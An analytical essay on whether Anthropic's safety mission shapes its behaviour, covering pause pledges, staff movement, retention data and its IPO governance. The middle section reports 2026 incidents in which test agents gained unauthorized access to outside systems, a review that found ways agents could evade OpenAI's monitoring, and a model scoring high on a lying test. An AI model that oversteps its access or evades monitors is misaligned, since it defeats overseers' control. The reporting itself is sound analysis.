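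Two other critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted this outcome in July 2024. They wrote that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because the investors behind billion-dollar training runs wouldn't tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Gallagher cites their forecast, which deserves more weight than an explanation made after the fact.

Whether it makes sense for a developer to stop alone depends on how likely its rivals are to follow. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that the chance of a good outcome might be 80 percent if Anthropic moves quickly and 60 percent if someone else does. Suppose it would be 90 percent if everyone slowed down. If Anthropic stops and its rivals follow with probability q, the chance of a good outcome is 0.9q + 0.6(1 − q). Stopping is then better than moving quickly only if q is above two thirds.

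Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. He argues that if one company stops, others can stop more easily, and that recent events have made the situation dangerous enough to justify stopping. Greater danger does lower the value of q needed to justify stopping. If moving quickly would succeed only 50 percent of the time with Anthropic in front and 45 percent with someone else in front, q would only have to exceed 11 percent.

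The argument also depends on how much better Anthropic thinks it is than its rivals. If the chance of success were 60 percent no matter which company led, even a small chance that rivals would stop too would favor stopping. Believing in its own safety mission can therefore give a company a reason to keep going.

A company that cared only about revenue could give the same explanation, so version 3.0 is hard to use as evidence about motives. The Risk Reports are harder to explain by revenue alone, because they require Anthropic to assess its own dangers in public.

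### How rivals treated their promises

Other companies had made similar promises. In 2025 OpenAI said that if a model's capabilities became "critical", it would halt development until it had strong safeguards, and Meta said it would stop if it couldn't reduce a critical risk. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened such pledges, in some cases by tying them to what competitors do. Anthropic clearly had a safety founding mission and Meta didn't, so having one evidently doesn't protect a pledge. But the companies may not have decided independently. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would treat version 3.0 as an excuse.

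Some companies kept their rules and stretched them instead. Gallagher, whose article draws on tracking by the watchdog The Midas Project, gives three examples:

- In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model that it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. Critics said its framework required safeguards against misaligned behavior that were missing. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous.
- That month Google released an upgrade that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for the earlier model. It initially said that its tests of the earlier model still applied, and later said it had run additional ones.
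- xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding.

xAI, the company furthest behind, broke its rule most plainly. That fits the theory that competitive pressure keeps trailing companies from showing restraint, but xAI also has a weaker claim to a safety mission than OpenAI does.

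### Two pauses in one summer

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. OpenAI's case was the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic reported three incidents on July 30, and on August 4 Britain's AI Security Institute reported another from its tests of a Claude model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security as well as problems with the models' behavior. After a wider search, Anthropic disclosed one more incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

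Both companies then paused some of their training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, compares the two responses.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | August 18 | August 31 |
| What stopped | Some training of its latest models | Some training of unreleased models |
| Length | Two weeks | Several weeks |
| New controls | Alerts within 30 minutes, and an automatic pause if staff can't resolve them in that time | Automatic blocking of attempts to escape a test |
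| Outside reviewers | METR and Redwood Research | METR |

Anthropic's pause looks longer than OpenAI's, but the difference may not mean much. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks, and that its largest planned run of that kind stayed on hold afterwards. Tests had suggested that its upcoming model Astra might have "critical" hacking ability. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved resources to safety work.

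One difference might reflect Anthropic's mission. Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security in April, three months before either company disclosed an incident. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that the attack had caught OpenAI's officials by surprise. Anthropic still had failures of its own, despite starting early.

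The written promises don't predict the pauses well. OpenAI still had a pledge about "critical" capabilities. Anthropic paused even though it had deleted its promise six months earlier and had said that it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails, according to Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

### The staff letter and the outside reviews

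The incidents also led to an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. Mowshowitz stresses that the letter asked for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate pause.

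Nolan reports that some people in the industry thought the letter had led directly to the training pauses. If so, pressure from employees may explain the pauses better than either company's mission or position in the race. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

METR has since reviewed different parts of the two companies' work, so its reviews can't show which company was safer. Its first review of Anthropic's August Risk Report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

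METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thinks the models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Karnofsky said the old policy had distorted this kind of judgment. If Anthropic did underestimate its models, removing the promise to pause hadn't solved the problem.

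METR and Redwood spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its own agents, and found several ways an agent could avoid detection. Both developers let outsiders look for embarrassing faults and publish at least some of them, which is itself a safety practice.

### Looking for a company without a safety mission

The similar pauses count against the idea that Anthropic's clearer mission makes it respond very differently from OpenAI. They also suggest that OpenAI's 2025 restructuring hadn't left it unwilling to stop. They are otherwise weak evidence about the effect of missions, because both companies were leaders, both had accidents, and both are safety-branded under several labelings. Both were also reportedly preparing to list on the stock market, which gave each a reason to look responsible.

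A researcher would want a third company that had the same accidents but no safety mission. Google DeepMind and Meta are the obvious candidates.

| Developer | Public incident of this kind | Race position | Safety founding | Announced a pause by September 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Leader | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Leader | Disputed | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Not among those Sanders listed | Leader | Disputed | None that Nolan reports |
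| Meta | Yes, according to Sanders | Behind | No | None that Nolan reports |

Neither Google DeepMind nor Meta is a good comparison. Google DeepMind may have had no incident to respond to, so its lack of a pause isn't evidence that it is less careful. Meta reported an incident, but it differs from the two leaders in mission and race position. It may have kept training because it wasn't founded to make AI safe, because it was trying to catch up, or because its models were less dangerous. A company could also pause without telling anyone.

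A public incident at Google DeepMind would be the most useful case. If DeepMind paused as its two rivals did, race position would look more important than an explicit safety mission. If it carried on, the mission would look more important, at least to those who don't think DeepMind was founded for safety.

### The six-week delay

Accidents can't explain Anthropic's next pause in the same way. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text. He said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted it. He might extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address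 security*).

The announcement followed an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which Amodei argued that AI capabilities were improving too fast for work on the risks to keep up. He still rejects a full halt. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace development, so the aim isn't unique to Anthropic.

Amodei called a six-week delay in pretraining "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of the delay, though he thinks this modeled figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is delayed.

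Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects this rule to have a larger effect if the company keeps to it as AI takes over more of the research, because the waits add up with each new model. In that case, Lifland estimates, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and thinks the company should stop.

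A delay that changes so little may also be a small sacrifice. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares even rose on the news. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway, which outsiders can't tell. But if Amodei believed that six weeks was a large part of Anthropic's lead, the decision is some evidence about his motives, even if he was wrong about the size of the sacrifice.

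Anthropic's longest known delay came earlier. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was. Anthropic's safety mission could explain the delay, but so could its lack of an existing product whose customers might leave.

The conclusion about Anthropic depends heavily on which of these episodes one picks. The table uses the same method as the earlier Pentagon example, starting from a 50 percent probability that the mission influences the company's decisions. A likelihood ratio above 1 raises that probability, and all the ratios are invented.

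| Episode | Sympathetic ratio | Resulting probability | Skeptical ratio | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude held back | 2 | 67% | 1.2 | 55% |
| Promise to pause dropped | 0.5 | 33% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Pentagon demand refused | 3 | 75% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Summer training pause | 1.2 | 55% | 1 | 50% |
| November delay | 1.5 | 60% | 1.1 | 52% |
| All five | 5.4 | 84% | 0.99 | 50% |

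Multiplying the ratios assumes that the episodes are independent, which is generous because the summer's accidents probably made the November delay more likely. Using all five is still safer than choosing one, because the estimate can depend heavily on the choice. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on a Tuesday in February 2026, and that Friday the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology because it had refused the Pentagon. A sympathetic observer would put the probability that the mission matters at 33 percent after considering only the first event and at 75 percent after considering only the second.

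## How a mission reaches practice: safety staff who left OpenAI for Anthropic

A few executives made Anthropic's decisions to pause, to refuse the Pentagon's terms and to drop a promise, and outsiders can only guess at their motives. It may be easier to check how a mission could influence such decisions. It could do so in at least six ways, and in each, a mission that affects behavior should leave different evidence from one that is only marketing.

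| Route | What we should see if it works | What we should see if the mission is only marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' preferences | Founders accept losses to reduce a risk, even when few people will notice | Founders are cautious only when it is cheap or brings good publicity |
| Who applies and stays | Safety-minded people accept lower offers to join, and leave if the company changes course | People come and go with pay and share prices |
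| Internal norms | Employees report problems early, and managers change their plans | Employees repeat the mission, but deadlines win |
| Staff who object or resign | Objections delay or change decisions | Managers listen politely and carry on |
| Formal rules | A rule stops something that executives wanted to do | Executives rewrite any rule that gets in their way |
| Reputation | Breaking a promise costs the company staff or customers | Breaking a promise costs it nothing |

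Founders' preferences are hard to test because each side can pick its own examples. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed nine things that made him doubt what kind of company Anthropic was, including $500 billion in computing deals and the end of its promise to pause. Amodei replied with a list of costly things Anthropic had done for safety, including strict filters on biology, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He conceded that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that these measures were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them.

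Formal control of Anthropic depends partly on who works there. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes a class of shares that lets employees vote on a few limited matters. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Hiring people who care about safety could therefore affect even a dispute over who controls the company.

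The prospectus also lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to the business (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). That is weak evidence that reputation restrains the company, since a prospectus tends to list almost anything that could go wrong. By August 2026 Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, and people still wanted to work there so badly that some candidates were paying more than $4,000 for private interview coaching (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*).

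### From OpenAI to Anthropic

The best public evidence is for the second route, in which the mission affects who applies and who stays. Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and started Anthropic with six former colleagues the next year. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and Nolan reports that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good.

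The staffing route predicts this. But founders tend to hire people they know, and these founders knew safety researchers. They might have hired the same people even without a written mission.

The clearest case is Jan Leike's move in May 2024. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, resigned within hours of each other. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Later that month he joined Anthropic to lead similar work.

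Leike's move closely fits the idea that a safety mission affects practice by attracting safety staff, because he objected to OpenAI's conduct and chose the rival with the clearest safety mission. Other departures fit less well. Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence instead of joining Anthropic. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, moved to Anthropic that August to focus on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. He said that OpenAI's leaders had supported such research, and he left Anthropic after about six months.

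*Mission as Management*, a commentary on Anthropic's culture, describes two more people leaving OpenAI after the Pentagon dispute of February 2026. The head of the robotics team resigned over the company's military deal, and a senior researcher announced a move to Anthropic. Pay is a less likely explanation than usual because both departures followed a specific decision about how the military could use AI, but these are only two cases.

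Many people who join Anthropic don't work on safety. In June 2026 it hired John Jumper, a Google DeepMind researcher who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, and two of his former colleagues soon followed.

### Hiring and retention

Two companies have published figures on how AI developers gain and lose staff. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used public LinkedIn profiles to see how many employees were still at a company two years after joining. These employees had joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Zeki Data, a British firm, used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reports its results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

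| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still there after two years (SignalFire) | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% |
| Hires for each departure (Zeki) | 22 | 5.7 | 2 | 3 |
| Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) | 152% | 97% | 27% | – |

Meta's retention figure covers the whole company. Google DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures is from the third quarter of 2026, and the other three ratios are from 2025.

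SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one.

Anthropic's lead in retention is large over OpenAI but only two points over Google DeepMind, whose safety label is disputed. Its lead in hires for each departure is bigger, but a company that grows quickly will have a high ratio even if people leave at an ordinary rate. Suppose a company's staff grows by a share g in a year, and departures equal a share x of the staff it started with. It must then hire g + x, so

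hires per departure = (g + x) / x = 1 + g/x

Zeki's figures give a departure rate of about 7 percent at Anthropic (1.52 / 21) and 21 percent at OpenAI (0.97 / 4.7). These are rough estimates, because the growth rates are averages since 2022 and the ratios are for 2025 only. If OpenAI had grown as fast as Anthropic while losing people at its own rate, its ratio would have been about 8.4 instead of 5.7. Faster growth therefore explains only a small part of the difference between the two companies' ratios.

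Another report from the venture firm SignalFire, *Code, culture, and competitive edge*, finds a much smaller difference, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all hiring engineers two to three times as fast as they lose them. Different definitions and dates probably account for some of the disagreement between the reports, but the disagreement is still a good reason not to rely on the figure of 22.

None of these figures separates safety researchers from other staff. Zeki also leaves out managers and executives, so it may not count someone like Leike. The figures show that technical people like working at Anthropic, and there are several possible reasons. SignalFire credits the company's culture, the freedom it gives researchers and Claude's popularity among programmers. It also notes that people tend to leave large, established laboratories for a fashionable startup. Current and former Google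 DeepMind employees told Nolan that one attraction of Anthropic and OpenAI was the chance to own shares before a stock market listing.

Offers that people turned down would be more informative. TechRepublic reports that Amodei wouldn't match the very high salaries Meta was offering. Anyone who stayed at Anthropic despite such an offer gave up a higher salary, although shares in a company about to go public might have been worth more.

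### Moving safety effort without adding any

When safety-minded people move from one developer to another, the difference between the two grows, even if the industry as a whole does no more safety work. If ten of them leave OpenAI for Anthropic, the gap in safety staff between the two companies widens by twenty, but the total across both stays the same.

The invented example below gives Anthropic and one rival a safety score each. Both would score 50 if Anthropic had no safety mission.

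| What the mission does | Anthropic | Rival | Gap | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Adds new safety work at Anthropic | 60 | 50 | 10 | 110 |
| Only draws safety staff from the rival | 55 | 45 | 10 | 100 |
| Adds new work, and the rival copies half of it | 60 | 55 | 5 | 115 |

The second and third cases have the same gap, but the combined score rises only in the second. The fourth has a smaller gap and the best combined score. We can't tell which of these happened from a scorecard that shows only the gap, and a bigger gap doesn't necessarily mean a bigger benefit.

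A move usually changes the total amount of safety work. Leike complained partly about computing power, so his work may have benefited if Anthropic gave him more of it. OpenAI could also have hired replacements, which would raise the total if they were new to the field. But OpenAI lost people who might have objected to later decisions, and less senior replacements may find it harder to object. For someone worried about AI risk in general, it matters a good deal whether OpenAI became more careless after these departures.

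The comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI is the most vulnerable to this problem. The comparison between Anthropic and Alibaba is less vulnerable, because few safety researchers seem to have moved between those two companies.

### When rivals copy

If Anthropic's "race to the top" works, rivals copy its practices and the gap between them shrinks. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that the forces behind this race are "hugely more effective" when the company practising it is at the frontier.

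The spread of safety frameworks is the usual example of other developers copying Anthropic, although the promises companies made at the Seoul summit and the prospect of regulation could also explain it. Any influence on Meta was slow, since Meta published its first framework 17 months after Anthropic's.

Competition probably spreads some safety practices much faster than others. Customers notice when a model makes things up or deletes their files, so a developer that fixes these problems puts pressure on its competitors to do the same. Customers are much less likely to notice that a developer didn't test whether its model could help someone make biological weapons. Developers will therefore probably be slowest to copy practices that address the catastrophic risks Anthropic's founders cared about most.

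Employees who change jobs can also take good practices with them. But according to SignalFire, engineers mostly move to Anthropic, so they are more likely to bring OpenAI's methods to Anthropic than Anthropic's to OpenAI.

A commitment from September 2026 offers a better test of whether rivals copy Anthropic. Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access to the company much like an employee's, so that they could check whether it follows its safety commitments and report incidents. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably to Amodei's wider plan. If their companies admit evaluators on similar terms before any law requires it, that would be fairly strong evidence of copying. Amodei also asked governments to make the practice compulsory, so there may be little time to see whether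 rivals adopt it voluntarily.

Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, because technology companies pursue profit unless regulation changes their incentives. He also points out that the company proposing a slower race was leading it at the time.

### More than 5,000 employees

A mission that works through a company's staff could weaken as the staff changes. Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November 2026. Fore had put the number at more than 2,500 three months earlier, so either the company doubled in that time or the earlier figure was out of date.

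Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to maintain its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Five people are a small sample, and former employees may be more critical than those who stayed. But Anthropic's growth rate makes their account plausible. At 152 percent a year, 100 researchers and engineers become 252 after one year and 635 after two. Even if nobody left, only 16 percent of the 635 would have been there two years earlier. At OpenAI's growth rate, it would be 26 percent. Anthropic can therefore keep nearly everyone it hires and still be made up mostly of newcomers, so its culture depends more on hiring than on retention.

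Anthropic seems to know this. Amodei has said he spends at least a third of his time on the company's culture. Interviewers reportedly ask candidates how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero as a result. Fore quotes one candidate who admitted on an anonymous website that they would not be happy. The question would screen candidates well if they answered honestly, but it has now appeared in the press, so a candidate with a coach can prepare the right answer.

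The mix of jobs is changing too. SignalFire (2026) found that the organization charts of six AI developers, including Anthropic, increasingly resemble those of big technology companies, especially in sales, marketing and design. In August 2026 Anthropic was advertising about 90 jobs in sales, more than 60 in AI research and engineering, and 47 in security. Salespeople can care about catastrophic risk, but they are less likely to have joined because of it.

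### The September resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, publicly resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

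Coxon gave up Anthropic shares by leaving. He told Axios that he had been at the company for four months and that the shares would have vested after six, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He still owned shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares makes it easier to believe that he was sincere, but four months is a short time to judge a company's culture, and his complaint was more about the race between the companies than about Anthropic in particular.

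The reaction inside Anthropic is better evidence about its norms. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His public statement that his own company has no plan is hard to explain as an attempt to make AI products sound powerful, which is how skeptics sometimes dismiss warnings of extinction.

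According to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". A company that used its mission only for marketing would probably have tried harder to contradict Coxon.

Employees at other AI companies speak up too. Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) relays a New York Times report that staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google had been organizing through encrypted chats and private dinners, partly to press their executives for a pause. A safety researcher at OpenAI and an employee of Google DeepMind also voiced their fears publicly. Many people who build AI may now be openly alarmed about it, whatever their company's founding mission.

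It is also unclear whether Coxon's objection changed anything. Amodei published his plan for slower progress within days, but he gave two other reasons for it, the speed at which AI had been improving since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face. The staff letter asking for a way to slow down had also come before the objection. The resignation may have affected the plan's timing more than its contents.

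In reply to the wider criticism, an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to show that a business can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and that it remains "true to our vision". This doesn't answer the former employees' specific complaint about its culture. Coxon, perhaps without meaning to, gave the company better support when he told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, though he worried about what the pressure to race would make it do later.

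## Anthropic's investors, customers and stock market listing

Coxon worried about future pressure, and Anthropic added a new source of it when it sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. Money could have influenced the company's conduct in either direction. Cautious investors and customers may have given Anthropic a financial reason to adopt its safety practices, in which case the founders' mission deserves less credit for them. Or investors who want growth may be weakening those practices, which would make the mission look less effective than it is.

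### Early backers and later ones

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. He had funded research on AI risk for years, and he stood to profit from a listing, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Readers of its AI Safety Index should know about this connection, even though outside experts assign the grades.

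FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder also gave money to reduce AI risk, was another early backer. After FTX went bankrupt, its estate sold a stake of roughly 8 percent in Anthropic to institutional investors in 2024 for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. That price valued the company at about $11 billion ($884 million / 0.08). A company can evidently lose a shareholder who cares about its mission through events it doesn't control.

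Amazon first invested in September 2023, the month Anthropic published its first safety framework. Augment puts Amazon's commitments at up to $33 billion, some of it tied to milestones. Anthropic's listing raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock in a private sale.

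| Investors | Money | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Holders of voting preferred stock, before the listing | $124 million in the first round, far more later | One of seven directors |
| Amazon | Up to $33 billion promised | 14.6% of the stock, no general vote |
| Google | About $10 billion at the listing, on top of earlier investments | 13.4% of the stock, no general vote |
| NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners | About $16 billion at the listing | Stock with no general vote |
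| The public | $81.3 billion at the listing | One vote per share, but all such shares together have 49.9% |

Tallinn invested after the founders chose their safety mission, and probably because of it. If he and similar investors encouraged caution, their influence is part of the mission's effect. Amazon and Google had another reason to invest, since Anthropic spends heavily on their cloud computing. They would probably have backed an equally capable developer with no safety mission. Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI, also bought Anthropic stock.

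### How investors without votes can limit a company

Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud provider, according to a funding announcement published by GIC, a Singaporean state investor. Five of the seven companies in the private sale also sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Their contracts determine when Anthropic can draw some of its financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner cautions that this doesn't show any supplier has used its rights to pressure the company.

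Anthropic's bills may be a stronger limit. It has committed to spending roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing. Mowshowitz puts its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal more than 13 years of revenue. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing, and a long pause would make that harder no matter who controls the board.

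In the short run, though, the listing makes it easier for Anthropic to be cautious. The company expects to keep about $117 billion from the sale, on top of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says it already had. Only about $71 billion of its commitments fall due in the year to September 2027. Amodei made much the same argument at the company's market debut, saying that having stronger finances "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

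Investors don't always push for less caution. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026), Amazon appears to have reported the weakness. If so, a non-voting shareholder helped take Anthropic's best product off the market. Amazon's motives are unclear, since it also develops its own models.

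### The trust and the founders' share

Anthropic's prospectus divides control among five classes of stock. This table combines the terms in the prospectus with accounts from NPR, Zinner and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Holder | Power | How it ends or changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | No end date, but all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders can dissolve the trust |
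| F (one share) | A company owned by the co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | Lapses once fewer than three co-founders have remained in that company for 90 days |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters | – |
| A | The public, co-founders and others | The other 49.9% of the general vote | – |
| N | Amazon, Google and other partners | No vote unless the law requires one | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |

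The co-founders own about 240 million ordinary shares each. Together, that is roughly a tenth of the company by Lichtenberg's figures. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, which would leave them with about 2 percent of the company but still 50.1 percent of the vote. If most of them can't agree on how to use the founders' share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

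The listing reduced investors' formal power. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), preferred investors had chosen one director until then. An academic paper covered by Fortune (2026) also found that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. Now nobody can terminate it without all seven co-founders, and Amazon and Google have no general vote.

The trust also gained its board majority only recently, and soon lost it. Trust-appointed directors first outnumbered the others on April 14, 2026, according to an online comment by Kingston, a business ethics professor. One of them resigned in May, and the trust still hadn't filled the seat in early October. That left the board split three to three, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could generally break a tie. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before the trust had a majority, and paused some training in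 August while the seat was empty, so neither decision shows what a board controlled by the trust would do.

Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once their special share lapses, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it slower for outsiders to take over the board. If the trust's share ever reaches someone who doesn't accept the mission, the directors must still follow the provisions on public benefit, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

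### Whether this protects the mission

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the best legal reason to think a safety mission helps. In a July 2026 case, a Delaware court held that directors of ordinary corporations must focus solely on shareholders' wealth, while directors of public benefit corporations must balance it against other interests. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, adds that the trust largely shields most of Anthropic's directors from the market. They could hold back a profitable model and keep their seats even if the share price fell.

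In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Gadinis illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors would have had to accept Musk's very high offer even if they had thought him the wrong owner, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern. But Gadinis thinks governance alone can't fulfill Anthropic's promises, and he considers monitoring the weakest point. Anthropic warns investors that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of its models, and that it may lose track of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code.

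Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School is more doubtful. He told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more tests, the founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralize their power. Employees would therefore be an important check on the founders, but they would lose a lot of money if the share price fell. NPR puts the combined stake of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. If that total includes the founders' shares, the average for everyone else is nearer $17 million. Wealth could make employees reluctant to support a costly delay, or make it easier for them to resign in protest.

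Even without such an alliance, the trust has little say over any particular release. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Anthropic's prospectus gives the trust no authority over strategy or daily management. Trustees choose directors, who supervise the executives who decide what to release. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement to leave the decision about a dangerous release to the board. At OpenAI, by contrast, the nonprofit's safety committee has explicit authority to stop such a release.

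Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped pick the first trustees. The chair runs a global health charity, and the other three trustees are the head of a national security think tank, a physicist, and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. One seat is empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trustees make up a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

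I think the critics have the stronger argument. The structure limits investors' power over Anthropic's founders much more reliably than it stops the founders from abandoning the mission. That is good for safety if the founders' convictions are sound and last, but it offers little if they change their minds. The trust gives some reassurance to outsiders who doubt the founders, but it has not yet overruled the founders in public.

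### Founder control at other developers

If founder control produced careful companies, other developers with controlling founders should do well too.

| Developer | Who controls it | Main source of money | Index score, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust and the co-founders | Outside investors and business customers | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation | Outside investors and customers | 2.28 |
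| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, whose founders hold most of the votes | Its parent's profits | 2.01 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Advertising | 1.32 |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | SpaceX and its investors | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng | Its parent hedge fund | 0.47 |

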